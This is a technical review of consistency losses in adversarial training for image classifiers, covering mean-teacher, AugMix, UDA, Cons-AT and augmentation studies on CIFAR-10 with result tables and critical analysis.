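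Augmentation helps only if it adds knowledge that the examples lack. If θ\* were known to be symmetric, averaging each input with its mirror image would halve the variance of the noise, as if there were twice as many examples. Repeating the flip would not reduce it further. The theorem assumes no such symmetry, so it can't explain the benefit of flips and crops.

The proof has another weak step. It starts from the fact that robust learning needs √d/log d times as many samples and concludes that the gap between the two error rates grows at that rate. An error rate can't exceed 100%, so the gap can't keep growing with d. The proof doesn't derive the error reached with a given number of samples from the number of samples needed to reach a given error. Theorem 1 therefore supports collecting more images, but any case for consistency training on copies of the old ones has to rest on experiments.

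### Averages of past predictions

When every training image has a label, a consistency loss can't add information about which class is correct, but it may still limit robust overfitting. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, attribute this overfitting to models memorising labels that put all the probability on one class. Such labels are too confident for some difficult images, and memorising them lowers robust accuracy on other images.

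Temporal ensembling keeps a running average of the model's predictions for each training image and penalises the squared distance between the current prediction and that average. Suppose the average gives the labelled class a probability of 0.5, and each update weights the old average by 0.9 and the new prediction by 0.1. If the model suddenly memorises the image and predicts 0.95, the average rises only to 0.545, and the penalty pulls the prediction back towards it. The running average also slows sudden changes that correct a mistake.

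Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Alleviating Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training With Consistency Regularization*, average the network's parameters instead. They train one network, the student, and maintain a second, the mean teacher, whose parameters follow the rule

θ_teacher = 0.999 · θ_teacher + 0.001 · θ_student

after each update. At 391 updates per epoch, the average mostly covers the last two or three epochs. The student's loss is cross-entropy on the attacked image plus 30 times the squared distance between its prediction there and the teacher's prediction for the clean image. The attack maximises both terms together. After training, the teacher is the model that people use.

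Zhang and colleagues compared the methods with an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10. Accuracies are for the best checkpoint. The last column gives the difference between robust accuracy on training and test images at the last checkpoint.

| Training | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack | Gap at last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard AT | 83.62% | 52.25% | 46.96% | 42.05 |
| With temporal ensembling | 82.56% | 56.03% | 50.30% | 18.76 |
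| With mean teacher | 83.56% | 56.25% | 50.75% | 17.41 |
| TRADES | 82.69% | 53.87% | 49.57% | 26.17 |
| With temporal ensembling | 83.88% | 54.65% | 48.97% | 20.30 |
| With mean teacher | 82.36% | 55.44% | 51.16% | 15.50 |

Both methods raised standard AT's accuracy under AutoAttack by more than three points at the best checkpoint, so they did more than early stopping alone. Temporal ensembling lowered clean accuracy by about a point. When added to TRADES, it raised accuracy under PGD-10 but lowered it under AutoAttack. Adding the mean teacher to standard AT raised clean accuracy from 56.96% to 58.17% on CIFAR-100 but lowered it from 86.84% to 84.52% with a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10.

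The last column is weaker evidence, because a smaller gap may mean that the final model is more robust on test images or only that it is less robust on training images. Without the last checkpoint's test accuracy, one can't tell how much overfitting the methods prevented.

When the teacher is wrong, its prediction can influence the student more than the correct label does. In the earlier example, the student predicts (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) under attack, the teacher predicts (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), and the second class is correct. The cross-entropy has the gradient (0.5, −0.6, 0.1), so gradient descent on it raises the second class's logit. Thirty times the squared distance has the gradient (−5.4, 5.3, 0.1), which lowers that logit about nine times as strongly.

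Zhang and colleagues therefore introduce the penalty only at epoch 100 and increase its weight gradually. When they started in the first epoch, clean accuracy was 79.46% instead of 83.56%, and accuracy under AutoAttack was 49.63% instead of 50.75%. Starting at epoch 100 without the gradual increase gave 81.75% and 50.55%. These results are consistent with the early teacher often being wrong, although a longer period under a strong penalty could also have lowered clean accuracy.

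It is less clear that the averaged teacher is a better reference than the model itself. When Zhang and colleagues removed the averaging, the gap at the end of training was almost the same, and the student's robust accuracy eventually came close to the teacher's. They conclude that the consistency loss reduces the overfitting and that averaging adds only a little accuracy.

Wang and colleagues collected results that suggest a larger role for averaging. Standard AT with averaged parameters and no consistency loss reached 49.89% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and 25.83% on CIFAR-100. Temporal ensembling reached 50.12% and 25.84% on the same type of network, with lower clean accuracy on both datasets. This 18-layer network differs slightly from the one in the table, so small differences from the mean teacher's 50.75% mean little. Even so, parameter averaging seems to provide much of the gain at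 the best checkpoint without comparing predictions.

A saved model can also serve as the reference. In *Sustainable Self-evolution Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2024) train a network on one type of attack after another and keep it close to the version from the previous stage so that it doesn't lose accuracy on clean images. This can also carry the saved version's mistakes into the next stage.

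### Are most remedies for robust overfitting forms of consistency?

Zhang and colleagues argue that most earlier remedies for robust overfitting were forms of consistency training, whether or not their inventors called them that. They sort the methods by the source of the predictions the model should match (the model itself, an ensemble of past predictions or a separately trained model), by how they measure disagreement, and by whether the loss compares clean images, attacked images or one of each. TRADES, temporal ensembling and Cons-AT fit this scheme. So do self-adaptive training, which softens the labels using past predictions, and a method that combines weight averaging with distillation (training a network on the outputs of trained models).

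They support the claim with an experiment. Adding a penalty on the distance between clean and attacked predictions to standard adversarial training made the gap between training and test robustness much smaller. Squared distance worked better than KL divergence but lowered clean accuracy more. The experiment shows that a consistency loss can reduce overfitting, but not that the other remedies work for the same reason.

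Several remedies that Zhang and colleagues mention don't fit the scheme. Early stopping, dropout (which switches off random parts of the network during training) and training against small changes to the network's parameters don't compare predictions. Whether "most" remedies are forms of consistency therefore depends on which ones are on the list.

A consistency loss doesn't prevent overfitting either. TRADES uses one from the first epoch, and its gap at the last checkpoint was still 26 points. In the MART experiments, TRADES also lost about three points of robust accuracy between its best and last checkpoints.

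Lower confidence could explain the results just as well as consistency does. Averaged predictions are usually less confident than labels, so matching them also keeps the model from becoming overconfident on its training images. Zhang and colleagues suggest that squared distance may work better because it reduces overconfidence. One could separate the two explanations by comparing each method with training on labels that are equally soft but don't come from any prediction. If these labels reduced the overfitting just as much, agreement between predictions would not be the cause.

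### Language models

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) use a similar loss for language models in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. They add irrelevant text to a prompt and train the model to answer as it would have without the addition. The added text might be a remark about which answer the user believes, or an attempt to get around the model's refusal of a harmful request. The training target is the model's own answer to the original prompt, so nobody has to write a correct one. As with virtual labels for images, if the model gets the original question wrong, or agrees to a harmful request without any addition, the training will preserve the mistake.

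## Consistency between adversarial examples of different augmentations

Most of the losses so far compare two predictions inside the ball around one image. A loss can also compare predictions for two augmented views of the image. Cons-AT combines the two ideas by attacking each view and comparing the resulting predictions.

### Small searched changes and large random ones

The perturbation ball and the set of augmentations are both neighbourhoods of an image in which the correct label should stay the same. The ball contains only small changes, and an attack searches it for a harmful one. Augmentations have no distance limit. Cutout, for example, blanks out a randomly placed square. If the square is half as wide as a CIFAR-10 image, it can replace 768 of the image's 3,072 values, many by a hundred brightness levels or more. Training normally draws augmentations at random rather than searching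 for the worst one.

Agreement between random views measures average consistency, so a model can give the same prediction on almost all views of an image and still fail on a few. With only crop and flip, one could check all 162 views, but larger sets of augmentations produce far too many. One can instead search for the augmentations on which the model fails, as an adversarial attack searches the ball of small perturbations around an image. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml, 2019) does this with spatial transformations. Adding a consistency penalty to standard or adversarial training reduced the error on the worst transformations by a relative 20% on CIFAR-10.

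Robustness to adversarial attacks may not carry over to other changes to an image. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) tested models on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the test set with 15 kinds of corruption such as blur, snow and JPEG compression. Averaged over four networks, the error was 29.0% after ordinary training and 27.2% after adversarial training. The paper's own method, which compares views of an image without attacking them, lowered the error to 12.5%.

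### Consistency between clean views

AugMix makes three altered copies of an image, each by applying one to three random operations, such as a rotation. It blends the copies with random weights, then blends the result with the original. The blending keeps the image recognisable, whereas a long chain of operations can distort it beyond recognition.

The training loss uses the original image and two such mixtures:

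−log p_y(x) + λ · JS( p(x), p(x₁), p(x₂) )

With three predictions, the JS divergence is the average KL divergence from each prediction to the mean of all three. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that it can't exceed the logarithm of the number of classes. With three predictions, it also can't exceed log 3, or about 1.10. The loss compares the label only with the prediction for the original image, so the mixtures influence training only through the consistency term.

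Hendrycks and colleagues tested the augmentations and the consistency loss separately on a WideResNet:

| Training | CIFAR-10-C error | CIFAR-100-C error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.9% | 53.3% |
| Random chains of operations | 17.0% | 43.6% |
| Random chains, with JS loss | 14.7% | 40.8% |
| Mixed chains | 13.1% | 39.8% |
| Mixed chains, with JS loss | 11.2% | 35.9% |

The consistency loss helped in every comparison, but most of the improvement came from the augmentations. On CIFAR-10-C, the full method improved on ordinary training by 15.7 points, and mixed chains alone provided 13.8 of those points.

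Xie, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training*, used clean views to learn from unlabelled images. Their method, UDA, trains a model's prediction for a strongly augmented image to match its current prediction for a lightly augmented version of the same image. The second prediction, the reference, stays fixed during the update, as in virtual adversarial training. UDA also sharpens the reference by making its largest probability larger, and on CIFAR-10 it skips images for which no class has a probability above 0.8. With 250 labelled CIFAR-10 images and the rest unlabelled, UDA had a test error of 5.43%.

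Xie and colleagues explain the benefit with a graph. Each image is a node, and a link joins two images if an augmentation can turn one into the other. If augmentations never change the correct class, every connected group of images belongs to a single class, and a consistent model can spread one label through the whole group. Training on labelled augmented copies reaches only the direct neighbours of the labelled images. In their illustration with 15 images and strong augmentations, training on labelled copies determines the class of nine images, while consistency training determines the class of all 15.

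Suppose that group i contains a share P_i of all images, and that m labelled images are drawn at random. The chance that a new image falls in a group with no label is

Σ P_i (1 − P_i)^m

With ten equal groups and 20 labelled images, this is 12%. With forty equal groups it is 60%, so augmentations that connect more images reduce the number of labels needed. The argument assumes that the model's predictions agree perfectly along every link and that another augmentation can reverse each change. Cutout breaks the second assumption, since no augmentation can restore the part of the image it erased.

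### Consistency when every image has a label

Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 usually has a label for every image, so it doesn't need consistency to spread labels to unlabeled images. In *Sample Efficiency of Data Augmentation Consistency Regularization*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2022) asked whether consistency still helps when every image is labeled. They compared two ways of using the same augmented copies. The first gives each copy its original's label and trains on all the images. The second uses labels only for the originals and requires the model to treat each copy like its original.

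A model with one input shows the difference between requiring consistent predictions and adding labelled copies to the training data. The model predicts w·x, and the augmentation doubles x without changing the correct output, so the true weight must be zero. Requiring the same prediction at x and 2x forces w to be zero. If noise in the training outputs would lead ordinary least squares to a weight of 0.5, adding labelled copies reduces the weight only to 0.3, because the model can still fit part of the noise.

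For linear regression with d inputs, N training examples and noise of variance σ², Yang and colleagues prove that the expected error above that of the true model is

- (d − d_aug) σ²/N with perfect consistency;
- (d − d_aug + d′) σ²/N with labelled copies.

Here d_aug is the number of independent directions in which the augmentations change the inputs, and d′ lies between 0 and d_aug. Consistency removes all the changed directions from the problem, while labelled copies may remove them only partly. With 30 inputs, 25 changed directions, 50 examples and σ = 1, the excess error is 0.1 with consistency and between 0.1 and 0.6 with labelled copies. The two errors can be equal. For example, if the augmentation in the one-input example reversed the sign of x instead of doubling it, labelled copies would also force the weight to zero.

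The theorem assumes that augmentations leave the correct output unchanged. When they change it slightly, requiring perfect consistency is too strict, so the penalty's weight must be limited. Yang and colleagues prove that, with the best weight, the excess error still goes to zero as the number of examples grows. Training on labelled augmented copies leaves an error that more examples don't remove, because the model keeps training on wrong labels. For two-layer networks, the paper compares only upper bounds on the errors, which is weaker evidence than the exact formulas for linear regression.

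They also trained a WideResNet on 10,000 labelled CIFAR-100 images with seven augmented copies of each. Test accuracy was 69.40% with labelled copies and 70.56% with a consistency weight of 5. With weights of 1 and 20, accuracy was below 69%, so the advantage depended on tuning the weight. Consistency had a larger advantage over labelled copies when each image had only one copy (70.06% against 67.92%). With ten random transformations in a row, it did worse than labelled copies (68.95% against 69.66%). Yang and colleagues think this happened because some copies no longer showed the original class.

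None of these tests involved an attack. Cons-AT also differs in that it applies the label to both augmented views and adds a consistency penalty. The theory makes it plausible that such a penalty helps beyond augmentation alone, but it doesn't predict the penalty's effect when it compares adversarial examples.

### The Cons-AT algorithm

Tack and colleagues draw their views from AutoAugment, a collection of image operations, such as rotations and colour changes, that an automated search selected for ordinary training. They combine it with crop, flip and Cutout. One training step for an image x with label y goes as follows:

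1. Draw two augmentations, T₁ and T₂, independently and apply each to x.
2. Attack each view separately with ten steps of PGD, starting from the current model. For standard AT, each attack maximises the cross-entropy with the label y inside its own ball of radius 8/255.
3. Compute the model's predictions p₁ and p₂ for the two attacked views, and average their cross-entropies.
4. Divide the logits behind each prediction by a temperature τ, and apply softmax again to get the scaled predictions p̂₁ and p̂₂.
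5. Add λ times the JS divergence between the scaled predictions, and update the parameters.

The complete loss is

½ ( −log p₁,y − log p₂,y ) + λ · JS( p̂₁, p̂₂ )

where p₁,y and p₂,y are the probabilities that the two predictions give the correct class. The default settings are λ = 1 and τ = 0.5. A temperature of 0.5 has the same effect as squaring each probability and rescaling the results to add up to one, so it makes the largest probability larger. Tack and colleagues chose a low temperature because adversarially trained models are less confident than ordinary ones.

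The attacks in step 2 do not use the consistency term, unlike those in the mean-teacher method of Zhang and colleagues. The penalty therefore compares two adversarial examples built to be hard to classify, not to receive different predictions.

Attacking two views doubles the computation for each image. To test whether this explains the results, Tack and colleagues cut training from 200 epochs to 100. Robust accuracy fell only from 56.38% to 56.10% under PGD-100 and from 48.57% to 48.50% under AutoAttack. Cons-AT therefore keeps almost all of its robust accuracy when it uses no more computation than standard AT.

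### What the extra term penalises

Suppose an image shows a cat and the classes are cat, dog and deer. Attacking the first view gives the prediction (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and attacking the second gives (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). The model still classifies both views correctly, but the first attack moved probability mainly to "dog" and the second mainly to "deer".

Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct class, so it is −log 0.6 = 0.511 for both views. Standard AT would give the same loss if both attacks had favoured "dog". The JS divergence separates the two cases. The mean of the predictions is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), and each prediction's KL divergence from the mean is

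0.3 × log(0.3/0.2) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.2) = 0.122 − 0.069 = 0.052

The JS divergence is therefore 0.052. With a temperature of 0.5, the predictions become (0.783, 0.196, 0.022) and (0.783, 0.022, 0.196), and the divergence rises to 0.080. With λ = 1, the total loss is 0.591, compared with 0.511 if the two predictions had been the same.

The loss thus constrains which wrong class the attacks favour, something the label alone leaves open. For the first view, the gradients with respect to the three logits are:

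| Part of the loss | Cat | Dog | Deer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −0.200 | 0.150 | 0.050 |
| Consistency | −0.063 | 0.099 | −0.037 |
| Total | −0.263 | 0.249 | 0.013 |

Since updates move against the gradient, cross-entropy alone would lower both "dog" and "deer". The consistency term lowers "dog" further but nearly cancels the reduction in "deer", because the second view gives "deer" a higher probability. The consistency term also raises "cat" slightly, although the two views already agree on that class.

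The penalty is zero whenever the model predicts the same probabilities for both attacked views, even if it classifies both views of a cat as "dog" or both as "deer". The cross-entropy still pushes both predictions towards "cat", so Cons-AT has a correction for shared mistakes that a consistency loss on unlabelled images lacks.

### Adding the loss to TRADES and MART

Tack and colleagues designed the penalty to be added to any form of adversarial training. The base method determines how to attack each view and where to use the label. The objective averages that method's loss over the two views and adds the JS term, which is the same for every base method.

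| Base method | Each attack maximises | Classification loss applies to | Consistency within each view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard AT | Cross-entropy | Attacked views | None |
| TRADES | KL from the clean prediction | Clean views | 6 · KL |
| MART | Cross-entropy | Attacked views | 6 · (1 − p_y) · KL |

With TRADES or MART, the loss contains two consistency terms. The KL term compares predictions on the clean and attacked versions of one view, and the JS term compares predictions on the attacked versions of two views. Together they indirectly link the two clean predictions, which no term compares directly. Tack and colleagues used λ = 1 for all the smaller networks but raised it to 2 when they added the JS term to TRADES or MART on a WideResNet-34-10.

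### The runner-up class

Tack and colleagues argue that attacks on different views of an image should lead to similar predictions because the direction of an attack contains information about the image beyond its label. In an example from their conference slides, the model gives a clean image of a panda a 70% probability of "panda" and 25% of "bear", and the attack changes these to 5% and 95%. The attack exploits a similarity to bears that was already present in the model's clean prediction. If the attack on another view of the panda leads to "cat", the model has relied on different similarities for the two views, which the penalty discourages.

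Tack and colleagues found that when the model misclassified an adversarial example, the predicted class was the most probable wrong class for the clean input in 77.45% of cases. If attacks led to the nine wrong classes of CIFAR-10 equally often, the share would be about 11%.

The figure shows that attacks usually push the model toward a class it already confuses with the correct one. This is expected when an attack has a small budget, because the runner-up is often the class that needs the least extra probability to overtake the correct one. The figure doesn't show that matching the attack directions makes a model more robust. Tack and colleagues give a single percentage and don't compare models trained with and without the penalty, so we can't tell whether the penalty made attacks on different views agree more often.

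The paper's own design tests also make this explanation less convincing. If attacks mostly push the prediction toward the clean runner-up class, then making the clean predictions for two views agree should also align most of the attacks. But a penalty on clean predictions lowered robust accuracy, so agreement about the runner-up can't be the whole explanation. Some of the benefit must depend on applying the penalty to predictions for attacked inputs.

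A more direct test would replace the JS term with one that compares only the probability of the correct class. In the cat example, this penalty would be zero, because the probability of "cat" is 0.6 in both views. If this penalty raised robust accuracy as much as the full JS term, agreement on the wrong classes would not matter for robust accuracy.

### Which views to attack

The test of clean predictions used an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10. All four versions trained with AutoAugment, and the three with a penalty used the JS divergence:

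| Training | Clean | PGD-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AT, no consistency loss | 85.41% | 55.18% |
| Consistency between two clean views | 88.01% | 53.11% |
| Consistency with only one view attacked | – | 53.20% |
| Consistency between two attacked views | 86.45% | 56.38% |

Comparing clean views gave the highest clean accuracy but lowered robust accuracy by 2.1 points. Comparing attacked views raised clean accuracy by 1.0 points and robust accuracy by 1.2 points. Accuracy under PGD-100 had a standard deviation of 0.22 points across five runs of Cons-AT, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

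The clean-view result fits the distinction between the two neighbourhoods. The penalty trains the model to keep its predictions consistent under large random changes, which helps it classify ordinary images but does not train it to resist attacks inside the ball. A network of limited size may then lose some robustness as training reduces the extra loss.

The result with one attacked view is harder to explain, because TRADES also compares a clean prediction with an attacked one, yet it improves robustness. TRADES compares them within a single view, where the only difference is the attack. With two views, the same penalty has to remove the effects of both the attack and the augmentation. This may be too demanding, but Tack and colleagues didn't separate the two effects.

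The penalty weight could also matter, because a weight that suits attacked views may be too large for clean ones, and Tack and colleagues report only one result for each design. The comparison also relies on PGD-100, which can exaggerate the benefit of a consistency loss, as their tests with TRADES show.

### Choosing the divergence and the temperature

Those tests compared three ways of measuring disagreement between the attacked views, again with an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10:

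| Consistency loss added to TRADES | Clean | PGD-100 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.87% | 50.83% | 46.32% |
| Squared distance | 83.05% | 54.32% | 47.30% |
| KL | 82.70% | 53.58% | 43.25% |
| JS | 83.63% | 55.00% | 47.68% |

JS scored highest on every measure. It beat training without a consistency loss by 4.2 points under PGD-100 but by only 1.4 under AutoAttack. With KL, robust accuracy rose by 2.8 points under PGD-100 but fell by 3.1 under AutoAttack, so testing only with PGD would have made KL look like an improvement.

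The first row matches the result for TRADES with crop and flip, while the other rows use AutoAugment, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the consistency loss. TRADES with AutoAugment and no consistency loss scored 46.03% under AutoAttack, which would make the gain from JS 1.7 points. Changing when AutoAugment starts raised TRADES to 48.50% without any consistency loss, so the training schedule mattered at least as much as the consistency loss.

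The model trained with KL had an average highest class probability of only 0.37 on clean images, compared with more than 0.56 for the other models. Tack and colleagues suggest that very low confidence makes a model vulnerable to AutoAttack. Low confidence can't be the direct cause, however, because scaling up the logits would raise confidence without stopping any of the adversarial examples. More likely, training with KL reduced the gaps between classes in a way that made the model easier to attack, and the low confidence is a symptom of this.

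The three losses also differed in strength. For the two predictions in the cat example, KL is 0.220, while the squared distance and JS with a temperature of 0.5 are both 0.080. At the same λ, KL therefore penalises this disagreement almost three times as much as the other two. The formulas for KL and squared distance also leave out the temperature. KL worked badly with these settings, but it might have done better with a smaller weight.

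Temperature itself had a modest effect. With standard AT as the base method, accuracy under PGD-100 was:

| Temperature | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 56.38% |
| 0.8 | 56.22% |
| 1.0 | 55.79% |
| 2.0 | 56.04% |
| 5.0 | 55.57% |

The lowest temperature did best, but the results span only 0.8 points, and a temperature of 2.0 did better than 1.0. Every temperature beat AutoAugment without a consistency loss, which reached 55.18%. Temperature also changes the size of the penalty. In the cat example, the JS divergence falls from 0.080 at a temperature of 0.5 to 0.004 at 5.0. The small advantage of low temperatures could therefore come from a stronger penalty as easily as from sharper predictions.

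### Adding a lightly augmented view

AugMix compares the original image with two strongly altered ones. Tack and colleagues built an adversarial version of this loss, with one crop-and-flip view and two AutoAugment views. They attacked all three and applied a three-way JS divergence. Accuracy under PGD-100 was:

| Training | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AT with crop and flip | 52.67% | 44.86% |
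| With the AugMix-style loss | 52.87% | 48.08% |
| Cons-AT | 57.39% | 56.38% |

The AugMix-style loss hardly changed robust accuracy at the best checkpoint, and robust accuracy still dropped substantially by the end of training. Tack and colleagues conjecture that a consistency loss for adversarial training should leave out lightly augmented views, because these bring back robust overfitting.

The 48.08% is also seven points below standard AT with AutoAugment and no consistency loss. If the classification loss covered the AutoAugment views too, the consistency penalty would have had to cause this large drop. But the classification loss may have covered only the crop-and-flip view, as it covers only the original image in AugMix. In that case, the variant lost the benefit of training on labelled AutoAugment views, and its low score is weak evidence about which views to compare.

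A later method, DAJAT, does well with both choices that failed in these tests. *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (Addepalli, Jain and Babu, 2022) introduced the method, which uses one crop-and-flip view and usually two AutoAugment views. It applies the TRADES loss to each view and adds a JS divergence between the clean predictions for all the views. The JS term is meant to use the easier crop-and-flip view to guide learning on the harder ones. Addepalli and colleagues report a better balance of clean and robust accuracy than earlier methods on 18-layer and WideResNet-34-10 networks.

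DAJAT also differs from Cons-AT in that it uses separate normalisation layers for the two kinds of view, because their pixel statistics differ, and it averages the model's parameters and perturbs them during training. Any of these differences could account for its results. The base loss may also explain why clean-view consistency did no obvious harm. In standard AT, the classification loss never uses the clean prediction, so a penalty on clean views acts at points where no other part of the loss does. TRADES pulls each attacked prediction towards the clean prediction for the same view, so when the clean predictions for two views agree, the attacked ones tend to agree as well.

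## What augmentation achieves without a consistency loss

Cons-AT adds a consistency loss to standard AT and replaces crop and flip with the much wider range of augmentations in AutoAugment. In their main results, Tack and colleagues compare Cons-AT with models trained on crop and flip alone, so those results measure the combined effect of both changes. Most of that effect comes from the augmentation.

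### The Cons-AT ablation

An ablation tests the parts of a method by training versions that lack some of them. Tack and colleagues trained four versions of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, each adding one part to the version before it. The table gives accuracy under PGD-100 at the final checkpoint. Corruption error is the average error on CIFAR-10-C, here with 19 kinds of corruption.

| Training | Robust accuracy | Gain from the added part | Corruption error |
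|---|---|---|---|
| Standard AT, crop and flip | 44.86% | – | 24.03% |
| With Cutout | 49.95% | 5.09 | 24.05% |
| With AutoAugment | 55.18% | 5.23 | 23.38% |
| With the consistency loss | 56.38% | 1.20 | 22.06% |

Augmentation accounts for 10.3 of the 11.5 points of robust accuracy, and the consistency loss for 1.2. The loss contributed more to reducing corruption error, which augmentation lowered by 0.65 points and the loss by another 1.32. AutoAugment alone reduced the error on 13 of the 19 corruptions, and adding the loss reduced it further on all of them.

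The 1.2-point difference may not come from the consistency loss alone. Cons-AT trains on two attacked views of each image in every update, while the version with AutoAugment alone trains on one, so the difference includes any benefit of the second view.

How much each part adds also depends on which parts are already present. The ablation has no model that combines the consistency loss with only crop and flip. If such a model scored 50%, the loss would add 5.1 points with crop and flip but 1.2 with AutoAugment, and AutoAugment would add 10.3 points without the loss but 6.4 with it. The ablation can't measure this interaction because it adds the parts in only one order.

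Much of the 10.3-point gain is recovery from robust overfitting. With crop and flip, standard AT had a robust accuracy of 52.67% at its best checkpoint, 7.8 points higher than at the end of training. Early stopping would have provided three quarters of the gain without any new augmentation. The final AutoAugment model is 2.5 points better than that best checkpoint, and the consistency loss adds another 1.2. The total improvement is much smaller when measured from the best checkpoint instead of the end of training, but the consistency loss accounts for a larger share of it.

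### Augmentation against early stopping

The choice of baseline also explains part of a long disagreement about augmentation in adversarial training. Rice and colleagues asked whether any common remedy for overfitting does better than early stopping. They added each remedy to standard AT on an 18-layer network and tuned its strength. Among the remedies were Cutout and mixup, which trains on weighted averages of two images and their labels. Converted from error rates under a ten-step PGD attack, the robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 were:

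| Remedy | Best checkpoint | Final model |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | 53.3% | 53.1% |
| Cutout | 53.3% | 51.2% |
| Mixup | 53.7% | 50.9% |
| 500,000 extra images with pseudo-labels | 59.8% | 52.9% |

The final figure for early stopping comes from the checkpoint chosen using held-out images. The other final figures are averages over the last five epochs.

Cutout and mixup both finished about two points below early stopping, and combining them with early stopping gained at most 0.4 points. Rice and colleagues found that a small Cutout square didn't prevent overfitting, while a large one made the images so hard to classify that the model learned less. The best square was 14 pixels wide. Only the extra images clearly improved on early stopping, but robust accuracy still varied so much from epoch to epoch that one had to pick a good checkpoint.

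The two papers agree about Cutout, although Tack and colleagues present their finding as a contrast to that of Rice and colleagues. In the Cons-AT ablation, Cutout reached 49.95% at the end of training, also below the 52.67% that early stopping would have given. The papers differ because Rice and colleagues didn't try AutoAugment. Tack and colleagues found that standard AT still overfitted with Cutout, but that colour changes prevented overfitting.

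Combining augmentations seems to be important. When Tack and colleagues trained with pairs of augmentations, adding colour changes or Cutout to crop and flip improved robustness further. *Rethinking data augmentation for adversarial robustness* (2023) reports a similar result from tests of five augmentation methods. The newer methods improved robustness only when combined with classical augmentations such as flips and rotations, and they could reduce it when used alone. How often training applied an augmentation also had a significant effect.

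### TRADES with AutoAugment

Gowal, Qin and colleagues also found little benefit from augmentation in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020). According to *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), they concluded that augmentations beyond padding and cropping don't improve robustness, but hadn't investigated the alternatives thoroughly.

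Tack and colleagues reply that the base loss matters. Gowal and colleagues used TRADES, whereas most of the Cons-AT experiments use standard AT. To test this, they trained TRADES on an 18-layer network without a consistency loss between views:

| Augmentation for TRADES | AutoAttack |
|---|---|
| Crop and flip | 46.32% |
| AutoAugment throughout | 46.03% |
| Crop and flip for 100 epochs, then AutoAugment | 48.50% |

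AutoAugment helped TRADES only when it began halfway through training. Tack and colleagues suggest that its augmented images are too hard for TRADES early on and make the model much less confident.

The TRADES loss rewards low confidence on images that the model can't classify stably, and does so much more strongly than standard AT. Suppose there are two classes, and the model gives the correct one a probability of 0.9 on a clean view but 0.1 after the attack. With β = 6, the TRADES loss is 10.65. If the model gave both classes 0.5 in both cases, the loss would be only 0.69. For the same change in predictions, the standard AT loss falls from 2.30 to 0.69.

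Another explanation is that TRADES has less overfitting for augmentation to correct. With crop and flip, its accuracy under AutoAttack fell by 3.0 points between the best and last checkpoints, compared with 7.2 for standard AT. AutoAugment's 10.3-point gain with standard AT was also measured under a different attack, PGD-100, and might be smaller under AutoAttack.

The reply can't explain the results of Rice and colleagues, who used standard adversarial training. It also doesn't show that augmentation improves TRADES more than early stopping does. The best checkpoint of TRADES with crop and flip scored 49.32% under AutoAttack, 0.8 points more than the model that switched to AutoAugment halfway through training.

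### Weight averaging, diversity and hardness

Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues revised the negative conclusion in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021). They found that common augmentations can significantly raise robust accuracy if the final model uses averaged parameters. Spatial compositions, which build a training image from regions of different images, worked best.

The positive result is for augmentations other than AutoAugment and for training with weight averaging, so it doesn't contradict what Gowal and colleagues found about AutoAugment. Tack and colleagues count Rebuffi and colleagues among those who saw no benefit from AutoAugment, and again attribute this to the use of TRADES.

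Weight averaging and augmentation could plausibly help each other. Averaging over many epochs is useful only if the models being averaged are good, and robust overfitting can make each model worse than the one before. An augmentation that delays overfitting gives the average more good models, even if it hardly improves any single one. Averaging also raises robust accuracy without new augmentations, so the contribution of a new augmentation is the difference in robust accuracy between averaged models trained with and without it.

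Li and Spratling (2023), in *Data Augmentation Alone Can Improve Adversarial Training*, make the stronger claim that augmentation can significantly improve both clean and robust accuracy on its own. They explain the earlier failures in terms of an augmentation's diversity and hardness. Greater diversity generally improves both kinds of accuracy. Greater hardness can improve robust accuracy, but only up to a limit, and it lowers clean accuracy.

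*AROID* (2023) builds on this account and introduces a way to learn augmentations during adversarial training. Diversity there means the number of distinct augmentations in training, so more diversity effectively enlarges the training set. Hardness means how difficult the augmented images are to learn under attack. If the images are too hard for the model to fit, clean accuracy falls and robust accuracy may fall too, even though overfitting decreases.

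The limit on hardness fits several of the earlier results. Cutout makes only one kind of change, so a larger square makes the images harder without adding much variety, and Rice and colleagues found no size that did better than early stopping. AutoAugment makes many kinds of change, and standard AT improved with it. The same augmentation may be too hard for TRADES at the start of training but not halfway through. However, unless researchers measure hardness before training, this explanation can fit almost any result, because they can describe any failed augmentation as too hard.

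### Removing crops and flips

The disagreement concerns augmentations beyond crop and flip, which clearly help. When Tack and colleagues removed either one from standard adversarial training, robust accuracy fell and overfitting worsened. With no augmentation, robust accuracy rose only during the first 5% of training.

Kozyra and Reinert (2026), in *TASER*, measured the effect for TRADES. Their method adds a penalty on how sensitive the model is to changes in its input, using an estimate of how the training images are distributed. It penalises sensitivity in the direction in which images become more or less common fastest, together with the curvature of the model's output. They trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with and without this penalty:

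| Augmentation | Clean, TRADES | AutoAttack, TRADES | AutoAttack, TRADES with TASER |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | 22.0% | 29.4% |
| Flips | 72.3% | 28.7% | 30.0% |
| Flips and crops | 74.1% | 34.4% | 25.7% |

Without the consistency penalty or any other change to the loss, flips and crops together raised robust accuracy by 12.4 points and clean accuracy by 6.9.

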